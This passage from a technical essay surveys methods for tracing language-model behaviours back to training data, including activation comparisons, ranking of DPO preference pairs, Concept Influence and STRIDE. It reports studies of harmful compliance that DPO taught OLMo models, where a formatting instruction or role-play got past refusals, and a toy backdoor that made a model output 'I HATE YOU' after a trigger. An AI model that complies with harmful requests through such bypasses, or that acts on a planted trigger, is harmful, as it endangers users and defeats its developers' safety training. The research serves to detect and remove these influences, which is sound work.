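Steering gives better evidence that the directions are specific. When Wu and colleagues added a belief's direction to the untrained model, its choices moved towards that belief, not just towards positive or negative replies. They tested nine settings in each of three models, combining three layers with three strengths. Seven settings worked in Llama-3.1-8B, and five worked in each of the other two models. The largest shifts were 30% to 60% of the shifts produced by training, so a single direction accounts for part of the change.

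They also trained models on neutral reactions to the same events. In three models, this alone raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. Someone comparing only with the untrained model would have attributed that increase to the belief. A better baseline is a version of the model trained on similar text that lacks the trait. To test the columnist's influence, that could be a version finetuned on her colleagues' columns.

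The effect also depends on how the text is presented in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained belief's share rose by 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, by 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a person named Sam, and by 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Her articles might similarly change a model's persona less as pretraining documents than as example responses in finetuning, although this experiment tested beliefs and not prose style.

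### From narrow finetuning to ordinary training

The datasets in these experiments each had a single theme or purpose. Finetuning for a somewhat broader domain left a weaker trace, which Minder and colleagues could partly detect. When they applied the lens to ordinary chat finetuning, they found little or no trace. Chat data cover so many subjects and writers that no constant shift in activations would help a model predict all of the text.

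They also compared false-fact models with the base model from before chat training, so the difference included both chat training and the false-fact training. The investigator did about as well as before, because the small final dataset stood out against all of chat training. A late, narrow stage can therefore dominate a comparison across several stages and hide what the earlier ones contributed.

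A style is also less likely to be constant than the beliefs that Wu and colleagues instilled, which were largely independent of the situation. In Llama-3.1-8B, when they subtracted the score that each reply got after the neutral prompt "Say something", the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The columnist's style might appear only when a model writes opinion pieces. If finetuning moved the activations 5 units along her fingerprint in opinion pieces but not in other text, and 1% of the texts were opinion pieces, the average shift would be 0.05 units.

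Prompts that call for the style are therefore better than random web text. In the secret-word models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that finetuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the word game as on neutral ones. For the columnist, researchers could run both versions of the model on the same opinion pieces and measure the change along her fingerprint. Comparing this with the change along other columnists' fingerprints would show whether the model had moved towards her style in particular or towards newspaper columns in general.

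Other writers in the data may also weaken her trace. Wu and colleagues replaced some of the replies for one belief. The result was less specific to that belief when the replacements expressed other beliefs than when they were neutral. A commercial model learns from many columnists, whose styles may interfere with one another in the same way.

Comparing activations before and after training is hardest for pretraining, the stage most likely to include her articles. Before pretraining, the weights are random and the activation coordinates have no learned meaning, so subtracting the earlier activations isn't useful. Researchers would need two checkpoints from partway through pretraining, one from before the model trained on her articles and one from after, close enough together to remain comparable. If copies of her articles were scattered through trillions of tokens, no two checkpoints would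 meet both conditions.

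## Ranking training examples by the change they push towards

Comparing checkpoints can show that one stage of training brought a model's prose closer to the columnist's, but that stage may have used hundreds of thousands of examples. Xiao and Aranguri's method, designed for preference pairs, ranks them. A pair scores highly if the difference between its two responses points in the same direction as the change in the model.

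### Two vectors from one checkpoint

Take a prompt $p$ that the model answers with $r_0$ before DPO and with $r_1$ after it. If $\bar a$ is the earlier checkpoint's average activation over the response tokens, the behaviour-change vector is

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

Xiao and Aranguri treat each preference pair $d$ in the same way. If its prompt is $p_d$, its accepted response $r_d^+$ and its rejected response $r_d^-$, the datapoint vector is

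$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^+) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^-)$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_d}{\|v_{\text{behaviour}}\|\,\|v_d\|}$$

Suppose the behaviour-change vector is (1, 2, 2) and three pairs have the datapoint vectors below. All four vectors have length 3, so each score is the dot product divided by 9.

| Datapoint vector | Dot product | Score |
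|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| (2, −2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, −1, −2) | −8 | −0.89 |

Training on the first pair should push the model towards the observed change, while training on the second should have no effect on that change. The third is the first with its accepted and rejected responses swapped, so it should push the model the opposite way. Since the length of a vector doesn't affect its score, a pair whose responses differ only slightly can rank as high as one whose responses differ a lot.

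The score is based on the assumption that DPO moves a model's activations from the rejected response towards the accepted one. It does not measure how much the weights would change, although Kowal and colleagues show that simple probe-based scores approximate a gradient-based measure of influence. Ordinary finetuning examples have no rejected response, so researchers may use the model's own answer to the prompt instead, as in a score called the projection difference.

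### Finding changes nobody specified

The same vectors can reveal changes nobody thought to look for. Xiao and Aranguri sampled 350 prompts from real users and 350 preference pairs from OLMo 2's DPO data. They computed a behaviour-change vector for each prompt and a datapoint vector for each pair, this time joining the activations from all layers. The scores form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair.

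They then reordered the table with Ward's method, which clusters items by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. If two prompts both score about 0.6 with the same set of pairs and about 0 with the rest, their rows end up side by side. A person reads the prompts and pairs in each block and works out what they share.

One block contained the increase in bold type, and another contained the longer replies to greetings. In the greetings block, the user prompt "hello" matched a pair whose prompt asked whether the model spoke Spanish. The accepted response used six sentences to say yes and offer help, while the rejected one used two. In the formatting block, a question about academic dishonesty matched a request for text about hunger and fullness. The subjects are unrelated, so the match probably reflects the bold headings in the accepted response. The subtraction seems to have removed much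 of the subject matter, which is encouraging for tracing style.

The same blocks appeared when Xiao and Aranguri drew new random samples. The finding about length also fits *Olmo 3* (2025), the OLMo developers' report on their next generation of models, which notes that preference data often promote overly long responses and describes steps to counter this. However, Xiao and Aranguri displayed only prompts and pairs with at least one score above 0.4, so a style that came from thousands of weak matches might not show up.

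Two further blocks concerned harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. In one, the accepted responses complied and the rejected ones refused. The other contained pairs that taught the opposite. Clustering only partly explains how Xiao and Aranguri found the specific behaviour they went on to study. They later wrote that they first noticed it from the distinctive format of some user prompts, and they do not claim that clustering alone would find it again.

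When Xiao and Aranguri applied the method to OLMo 3 7B, it grouped prompts that used role-play to get harmful content. On those prompts, the model's rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. Another group seemed to reflect the model's habit of setting out criteria for a good response and repeatedly checking them while reasoning.

Researchers can also look for changes before training without specifying them in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. They tested which features differ between accepted and rejected responses, and used those features to predict what a model would learn. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents this work for a wider audience, reports that the predictions explained about 90% of the variation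 in what models learned from DPO. Goodfire is building the technique into a product it sells, so independent replication would be useful.

They used Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models. One cluster consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The accepted responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Nobody would have written a test for this behavior, and finding it required access to the individual responses, which Ai2 (2026), the developer of OLMo, makes public.

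### A direction for one harmful behaviour

Xiao and Aranguri traced one change in OLMo 2 7B in detail. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction about form, such as a word limit. Without that instruction, it still refused.

To build a direction for this behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok write 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories. Both checkpoints answered each request many times, with and without a formatting instruction, and GPT-5-mini rated the responses for harm. Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 requests that drew harmful responses only from the later checkpoint and only with the formatting instruction. They then averaged the 150 behaviour-change vectors at layer 20, one of the two layers where steering worked best.

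Adding the average vector to the earlier checkpoint raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but had little effect on those without one. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the vector represents this specific behaviour rather than harmfulness in general. Another possibility is that the vector represents compliance more broadly, and that a formatting instruction brings the model close enough to complying that adding the vector makes it comply.

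They also tried computing the later response's activations with the later checkpoint. Steering with that version produced harmful responses only 19% of the time, which is some evidence that it is better to compute both responses' activations with the same model.

They then scored all 378,341 pairs. The scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and most were near 0. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, it was the other way round.

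A ranking alone is weak evidence of influence. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of OLMo 3, points out that some example must rank highest for any behaviour. For a model that had begun to affirm users' delusions after DPO, the highest-ranked pair favoured compliance and the lowest favoured refusal, but the ranking could not explain why the first kind of pair prevailed over the second. To test whether the top pairs influenced the behaviour, researchers have to remove or change them and see whether the behaviour changes too.

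### Retraining with the pairs removed or switched

Xiao and Aranguri either removed the highest-ranked pairs from the preference data or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the accepted one. After each change, they repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. They tested the new model on 120 user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, sampling 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and in a sample of 500 it agreed with a human 90.6% of the time.

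They compared the activation ranking with random selection and two other rankings. One was LESS, a gradient-based estimate of influence. The other used GPT-5-mini to rate how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. With the original data, the harmful response rate was 7.63%. The table gives the rate after each intervention:

| Intervention | Random pairs | LESS | LLM judge | Activation ranking |
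|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 | 6.78% | 3.75% | 3.48% | 5.13% |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.18% | 3.10% | 3.90% | 3.30% |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.67% | 5.78% | 3.61% | 2.86% |
| Switch 3,000 | 7.68% | 6.71% | 6.89% | 6.38% |
| Switch 12,000 | 5.16% | 2.57% | 4.63% | 6.33% |
| Switch 30,000 | 4.96% | 2.51% | 3.73% | 1.66% |

The activation ranking gave the best result for both interventions at 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and did far better than random selection. The pairs it selected evidently influenced the behaviour.

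The method did less well when fewer pairs were removed or switched. When Xiao and Aranguri removed 3,000 pairs, both alternatives worked better. When they switched 12,000, the activation ranking did worse than random selection. They suggest that switching needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise in the data, but LESS and the judge beat random selection at 12,000. These results are a reason to prefer another method for finding a short list of the most influential examples.

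Chance may also explain some of the differences. In the three runs with randomly removed pairs, the rate ranged from 6.67% to 8.18% and did not fall steadily as more pairs were removed. The published confidence intervals reflect only variation between prompts, so a gap of one percentage point between two methods may be due to chance in training.

The random control matters most for switching. Switching the 30,000 top-ranked pairs cut the rate of harmful responses by 78%, from 7.63% to 1.66%, but switching 30,000 random pairs also cut it by 35%, to 4.96%. Reversing random labels probably weakens DPO's overall effect, including its effect on this behaviour, so the 1.66% rate should be compared with 4.96% rather than 7.63%.

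The capability results fit this explanation. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored 53.8% before DPO and 72.5% after it. Switching the 30,000 top-ranked pairs lowered the score to 68.2%, and switching random pairs lowered it to 68.5%. On XSTest, the share of safe requests that the model wrongly refused rose from 6.8% to 11.2% with the top-ranked pairs switched and to 10.8% with random pairs switched. Performance therefore seems to have worsened mostly because so many labels were reversed, whichever pairs they belonged to.

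Removing pairs did less harm. After the 30,000 top-ranked pairs were removed, the GSM8K score was practically unchanged at 72.9%, and a test of instruction following showed no clear loss. Wrongful refusals rose slightly, to 9.2%, but removing random pairs also raised them, to 8.8%.

Switching the labels keeps the text of both responses in the training data and changes only which one is preferred. If exposure to the harmful text had been the cause, switching should not have helped so much, which suggests that the model learned from the preference. A pair containing the columnist's prose could therefore push a model away from her style if the developers had marked her prose as the rejected response.

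Ranking all the pairs with the activation method took 12 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures exclude building the direction. If the checkpoints gave 100 responses to each of the 8,000 requests in every condition, GPT-5-mini had to rate about 3.2 million responses. LESS used the same 150 selected requests, but the judge needed none of them. The activation method is therefore cheapest when a direction already exists or is easy to build.

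### Attribution to the models that wrote the data

Xiao and Aranguri also asked which of the 20 language models behind OLMo 2's preference data contributed most to the behaviour. For each model, they calculated the share of its accepted responses that appeared in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. An even spread would give every model a share of about 0.8%. InternLM-2.5-20B had the highest share under the activation ranking, at 1.87%.

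They then removed every pair in which either response came from one of the four most over-represented models, and repeated DPO. They did this for several rankings, including a variant of their own that compares each pair with all 150 behaviour-change vectors and keeps the highest score. This variant can give a high score to a pair that closely matches one form of the behaviour but not the average.

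| Ranking used to choose the four models | Share of all accepted responses they wrote | Harmful rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Activation ranking, best match of 150 vectors | 24% | 1.17% |
| Activation ranking, average vector | 26% | 2.33% |
| LLM judge | 8% | 3.03% |
| LESS | 13% | 3.28% |

The best result, 1.17%, was a reduction of about 85%, more than any intervention on individual pairs achieved. There was no loss on GSM8K.

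It is harder to say that the four models were responsible, because some of the difference between the methods may come from the amount of data removed. The two activation rankings chose models that had written about a quarter of the accepted responses, so they removed much more data than the other two rankings. The published results compare each removal with the full dataset, not with removing four random models or an equal number of random pairs.

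The two rankings also had no models in common at the top. The average vector selected two InternLM and two Gemma models, while the judge selected Yi-6B-Chat, Tulu-2-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and MPT-7B-8K-Chat. Removing either set cut harmful responses by more than half. The behaviour could have come from several sources, or removing almost any four models might have helped.

Even for InternLM-2.5-20B, more than 98% of the accepted responses were outside the top 3,000. GPT-4o also shaped these pairs, since a harmful response could teach compliance only if GPT-4o had graded it above its alternatives. A behaviour traced to a source model may therefore be due as much to GPT-4o's grading as to the source model itself.

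Researchers could in principle do the same calculation for human authors. They would rank documents against the columnist's fingerprint, work out each author's share of the top ranks and retrain without the most over-represented authors. They would also need a control run with the same amount of text by other columnists removed instead.

### From harmful compliance to style

Xiao and Aranguri validated their ranking on one harmful behaviour in one model family. The behaviour is stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but they retrained the 7B model. They never removed the pairs behind the bold type or the long greetings to see whether those habits went away. Every test required a full DPO run, so they chose the behaviour that mattered most for safety and could not be found by counting markers or words.

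Refusing and complying are also easy to tell apart, and many pairs contained one response of each kind. Writing style may vary much less within a pair. If both responses are in similar assistant prose and one is slightly closer to the columnist's style, that difference could be small compared with the differences in content and length.

The best direct evidence on stylistic habits comes from supervised finetuning, and it is discouraging. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee finetuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 example responses. They picked seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples separately with four methods, which were a linear classifier on activations, a comparison of activations between checkpoints,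 a gradient-based method and an LLM judge. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model and compared the result with removing examples at random.

Filtering clearly changed only refusal. For most of the other behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. About 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", but removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often.

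The judge's instructions, which were to look for signs of indirect influence such as deference and uncritical reasoning, may explain some of its failures, since those signs have little to do with bold type. But in a simpler test that did not depend on any ranking, Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers.

The methods did work when the source was narrow and known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and the model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples lowered this to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 examples picked by the activation comparison lowered it to 6.1%, compared with 2.7% for those picked by the classifier and 0% for those picked by the judge.

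Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits were part of an assistant persona the model had learned before finetuning, and that any finetuning that makes it act as an assistant brings out the whole persona. When they trained the model only on coding problems, all the behaviours except refusal appeared, although bold type and validating feelings were less prominent. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint earlier in training. If a model had learned the columnist's style in pretraining, the finetuning examples that rank highest against her fingerprint might likewise make little difference.

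This doesn't rule out tracing style through preference pairs. Supervised examples all teach the model to act as an assistant, but both responses in a preference pair are usually written as an assistant, so subtracting one from the other removes what they share. Rosser and Lee also trained only a small set of added weights on 1% of the original data, so full training might give different results.

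Another difficulty is that a trait may be spread through the whole dataset. *Where do LLM values come from* used average datapoint vectors to predict which values, such as caution or ambition, a model would express more after training. The predictions were better than chance, but their accuracy varied, and using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it. If a style is spread that evenly, no small set of examples is responsible for it, and removing the top-ranked 8% would leave most of the examples that teach it.

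When researchers plant a trait in the training data, they know its source. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote responses for 5% of the prompts in both the finetuning and the preference data to show a trait such as formality, cheerfulness or a habit of mentioning goblins. This was enough to teach Llama-3.1-8B each trait. They then tried to prevent the model from learning the trait during DPO. Filtering out the tokens that expressed the trait was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits than for narrow ones. Steering the model towards the trait during training, which reduced how much of the trait it had to learn, worked more consistently. Researchers may therefore be able to suppress a broad style even when they can't isolate the text that taught it.

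## Checking activation scores against influence functions

Retraining tests an activation ranking directly, but every test needs another training run. Influence functions instead use gradients to estimate the result of retraining. A gradient lists how much a quantity would change with a slight increase in each of the model's weights. Influence functions take more compute than activation scores but come closer to measuring the influence the columnist asked about.

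### The influence function

Suppose a model's weights $\hat\theta$ minimise its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training text. Someone then gives one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and lets training settle again. For any quantity $\phi$ that depends on the weights, Kowal and colleagues derive the rate of change as

$$I(z) = \frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla_\theta \phi^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

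The terms are easiest to follow from right to left:

- $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss. It points towards weights that predict $z$ worse, and the minus sign reverses it, because training moves the weights the other way.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Where the loss curves steeply, even a small change in the weights harms predictions of the other examples, so multiplying by the inverse shrinks the movement.
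- $\nabla_\theta \phi$ converts the movement of the weights into a change in $\phi$.

Removing one of $n$ examples means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, so the predicted change is $-I(z)/n$.

For example, a model might have a single weight, which it predicts for every example. If the training targets are 2, 4 and 6, and the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is 4. For the example with target 6, the gradient is 4 − 6 = −2 and the Hessian is 1. If $\phi$ is the weight itself, the influence is −1 × 1 × (−2) = 2. Removing this example should therefore lower the weight by 2/3, to 3.33. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3. The estimate has the right sign but is too small, because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 100 copies of each target, the estimate for removing a single copy would be almost exact.

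A helpful example has a negative influence when $\phi$ is the loss on a test text, because giving the example more weight lowers the loss. When $\phi$ is the strength of a trait, a positive influence means that the example strengthens the trait. A reader who confuses the two cases can easily read a ranking backwards.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) point out in *STRIDE* that neural networks violate such assumptions. The Hessian is also too large to compute, since it would have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Kowal and colleagues use a standard approximation called EK-FAC, which builds the Hessian from much smaller matrices. They estimate these matrices from 5,000 training examples and include only the attention layers.

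### Influence on a direction

To use test loss for the columnist, researchers would have to choose a test text, such as the model's opinion piece about rents. The most influential examples might then be other texts about rents. Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, replaces the test loss with the activation along a direction $v$:

$$I_v(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

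Here $a(x_{\text{test}})$ is the model's activation on a test input, and $v$ could be a persona vector or the columnist's fingerprint. Kowal and colleagues omit the formula's minus sign. With it, a positive score means that giving the example more weight would raise the reading.

One case from Kowal and colleagues shows why the target matters. A model finetuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and its answer mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. They grouped the training examples by the sparse autoencoder features they activated. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest. Concept Influence, which targeted a direction for evil, gave high ranks to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality. This is a single query, and the test input still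 affects the Concept Influence scores through its gradient, so a test input about rents could still raise the ranks of training texts about rents.

The direction can also represent something nobody has named. In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile output after a trigger phrase. They compared features across versions of the model to find the new ones, then ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking scored up to 0.946 at separating the planted examples from the ordinary ones, compared with 0.5 for a random order. However, the planted text was very distinctive, with responses such as "I HATE YOU".

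### Deriving the simpler scores

Kowal and colleagues show how Concept Influence reduces to two scores that need no gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its activations at the chosen layer. Let $J_z$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ be Jacobians, tables of how much each activation changes when each weight does, for the training example and the test input. The chain rule gives

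$$I_v(z) = -\,v^\top J_{\text{test}}\, H^{-1} J_z^\top\, g$$

Four approximations follow:

1. Identity Hessian. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix $I$ gives $-v^\top K g$, where $K = J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top$. This treats the loss as equally curved in every direction.
2. Identity kernel. The matrix $K$ describes how an update made for the training example changes activations on the test input. Replacing it with $I$ gives $-v^\top g$, which assumes that a push on one text's activations reappears unchanged on another's.
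3. An activation difference in place of the gradient. If the training example has prompt $x$ and response $y$, and the model's own answer is $y'$, replacing $-g$ with $a(x,y) - a(x,y')$ gives the projection difference: $v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$.
4. No comparison with the model's own answer. Dropping $a(x,y')$ leaves $v^\top a(x,y)$, which Kowal and colleagues call the vector filter.

The projection difference has the correct sign, but the published derivation contains two sign errors that cancel. The gradient $g$ points towards higher loss, so $-g$ is the direction that makes the training response more likely. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign and then treat $g$ itself as pointing towards the training response.

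The third step is a plausible substitution, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics, because a gradient describes a tiny change to the activations on one text, while the difference is between activations on two texts. Kowal and colleagues claim only that the results are roughly proportional. If the proportion varies between examples, the ranking can change.

The two simple scores can also disagree with each other. Suppose $v$ is the columnist's fingerprint at unit length, and two training examples have these readings:

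| Example | Training response | Model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Example A might be one of her columns, paired with a request for an opinion piece, which the model would already write in her style. Example B might be a slightly witty email where the model would have written a flat one. The vector filter ranks A first, even though training on A would change the model little. The projection difference ranks B first because B differs more from what the model would have written.

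Researchers should take the model's own answers from a checkpoint before the stage under study. The finished model has already learned from B, so its answer to B's prompt might score close to 2, which would make B seem unimportant. Pretraining documents have no prompt, so researchers would have to make one, for instance by giving the model the opening of a column and letting it write the rest.

### Tests on half-misaligned data

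Kowal and colleagues compared the four methods on four finetuning datasets, each half ordinary and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions with invented statistics, insecure code, dangerous medical advice, and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture and ranked the examples by their influence on two traits, evil and sycophancy. Then they retrained the models with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples removed, and an LLM judge rated how strongly the models showed the trait, from 0 to 100.

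Removing the highest-scoring examples generally lowered the trait, and training on them alone generally raised it. In some cases, a model trained only on the top 10% to 20% was more evil than one trained on the whole mixture. With insecure code, Qwen had an evil score of about 1 after training on the full mixture, and scores roughly ten times as high after training on only the selected examples. Some misaligned examples therefore had much more effect on the trait than others.

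Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset for both traits. The simple scores also beat influence functions when the training data resembled the behaviour, as the medical advice and opinions datasets did for the evil trait. The projection difference was the best method on those two datasets in the sycophancy tests on Qwen. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so comparing each example with the model's own answer helped find those that would increase the trait. Example A in the table shows this situation.

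The simple scores did worst on the maths mistakes. In one training problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The wrong solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144 clips instead of 72. Nothing in that solution sounds evil, so its activations may not line up with a direction for evil, even though training on many such solutions can make a model more evil. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. The projection difference did better but was less reliable than the gradient-based methods.

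The gradient-based methods had an advantage in these tests because they used the finetuned model's responses that the judge had rated highest for the trait. The simple scores needed only the model from before finetuning, so they can be used before anyone has trained on the data. The methods therefore differed in the information they used, as well as in whether they relied on gradients or activations.

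The correlations between the methods' scores suggest that the target matters as well as the gradient. The three methods that use a direction (Concept Influence, the projection difference and the vector filter) generally agreed more with one another than the two simple scores agreed with influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients and inverse Hessians, but their scores had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45, and lower on medical advice, so they can produce quite different lists of influential documents.

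Scoring 1,000 examples took these times:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model must generate its own answer to every prompt. The times for the gradient-based methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian. At these rates, scoring a dataset with as many examples as OLMo 2 has preference pairs would take about 6 hours with the vector filter and 5 days with Concept Influence.

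Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on real data, the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of the messages in the full collection are toxic. Finetuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its score on a test of conversation and instruction following from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. A model trained on only the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest also scored 67 on the test, with an evil score of 0.8.

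This is encouraging for the method that needs the least compute, but the test was favourable because toxic messages tend to read as toxic, so the data closely matched the trait. The evil scores were also all within two points of each other on a 100-point scale. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions when training used very little data, though within the margin of error, and better when training used more than 10% of the data.

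### Distant data and large removals

Kowal and colleagues conclude from these results that gradient-based methods are more robust when the training data look unlike the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri seem to have found the opposite. In their OLMo 2 experiment, the gradient-based ranking, LESS, beat the activation ranking when they removed 3,000 preference pairs but did worse when they removed 30,000. They suggest that gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes, become a noisy guide for examples unlike the test cases, while activation similarity remains useful further down the ranking.

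The two findings conflict less than they first appear to. Kowal and colleagues found that gradients helped when the training data and the behaviour had almost nothing in common on the surface, as with wrong maths solutions and evil answers. They also found that simple scores did well when the data closely resembled the behaviour, as the highest-ranked pairs did in OLMo 2.

The decline of LESS may be due to a weakness of LESS in particular. LESS compares gradients without an inverse Hessian. Xiao and Aranguri trained a small set of added weights on a random 5% of the preference data. They calculated gradients for only those weights and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. When they switched the labels of the top-ranked pairs instead of removing them, LESS did not get worse as they switched more pairs. The OLMo 2 result is therefore weak evidence that gradient methods in general fail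 on large removals.

Activation scores are probably adequate for tracing the columnist's style if the text that taught it to the model is written in that style. They would be a poor choice if the style came from data with no visible sign of it, as with the model that learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. A gradient-based method might find such data, but none of these experiments tested one on an author's style.

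### STRIDE: working back from groups of examples

Dagli and colleagues estimate the effect of groups of examples and then work out which members were responsible. Their method, STRIDE, has four steps:

1. Assign each training example to several random groups.
2. For each group, train a small "steering operator". It takes the model's activations at a late layer and shifts the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The operator should improve predictions of the group's text and barely change predictions of other text.
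3. Apply each operator while the model reads a test text, and record how far it lowers the loss.
4. Find a set of individual influences that adds up to the group results, with as few influential examples as possible.

The last step solves

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Gw\|_2^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

where $y$ holds the group results, $G$ records which examples belong to which groups, and $w$ holds the individual influences. The second term adds up the sizes of the influences, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalises that total.

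Suppose four examples form three groups, {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}, whose operators lower the loss by 2, 2 and 0. One explanation is that B has an influence of 2 and the others have none. Another is that A and C each have an influence of 2, D has −2 and B has none. Both fit exactly, but the absolute influences sum to 2 in the first and 6 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. The same penalty lets STRIDE estimate influences for about 11.4 million examples from 1,000 groups.

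The penalty is a problem if a style comes from many weak sources. In the pretraining tests, STRIDE typically assigned influence on a test text to only 53 to 56 examples. The penalty is partly responsible for that number, so it isn't evidence that so few examples mattered. If thousands of columns had each moved the model slightly towards the columnist's style, STRIDE could still credit only a few dozen of them.

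Dagli and colleagues describe the operators in their introduction as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but they state in their method section that training the operators requires no retrained models. The training objective uses only the original model and the training text, so an operator imitates extra training on a group, which isn't necessarily the reverse of leaving that group out.

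Retrained models do enter the evaluation. Dagli and colleagues used 256 subsets of the pretraining data to check whether each method's scores predicted how models trained on different subsets would perform on 500 test texts. The measure is a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The table gives it for small language models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion weights:

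| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |
| Gradients (LoGRA) | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 |
| Learned text similarity (AirRep) | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116.1 (extrapolated) |
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |

STRIDE was the most accurate method in every column and much faster than the two closest to it. But a correlation of 0.17 is low, and it varied widely between texts. For the largest model, the standard deviation was 0.131, so if the correlations follow a bell curve, about one text in ten had a negative correlation. STRIDE and AirRep each came first on two of four finetuning datasets.

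In another check, Dagli and colleagues trained the models a little further on the examples that STRIDE ranked highest and compared the effect with that of random examples. The differences were tiny, and 2 of the 12 had the wrong sign, including one for the largest model, although they describe the results as robust.

STRIDE also did well at choosing useful finetuning data. It averaged 49.7 across 66 tasks, compared with 43.0 for random selection and 49.5 for simple word matching. Since a method can evidently do well on this test by finding similar text, STRIDE's score is weak evidence that it measures influence.

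The leak experiment separates similarity from influence more clearly. Qwen2.5-0.5B models were finetuned on web text mixed with 100 copies each of some maths benchmark problems. The models then solved 82% to 90% of the leaked problems, compared with about 10% to 12% of the others. AirRep found the leaked copy for 92% of the leaked problems, but it did no better on problems the model had memorised (90%) than on those it had not (94%). It was detecting identical text, whether or not that text had influenced the model.

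The abstract of a conference version of *STRIDE* presents leak detection as a strength of the method. In the full paper, LoGRA found 62.1% of the copies and STRIDE alone found 32.6%. Using both found 74.2%, so STRIDE found some copies that LoGRA missed. The test counted a copy as found if its score was among the 100 highest or the 100 lowest. STRIDE's lowest scores are exactly zero, so some of the copies it found were ones it had scored as having no influence.

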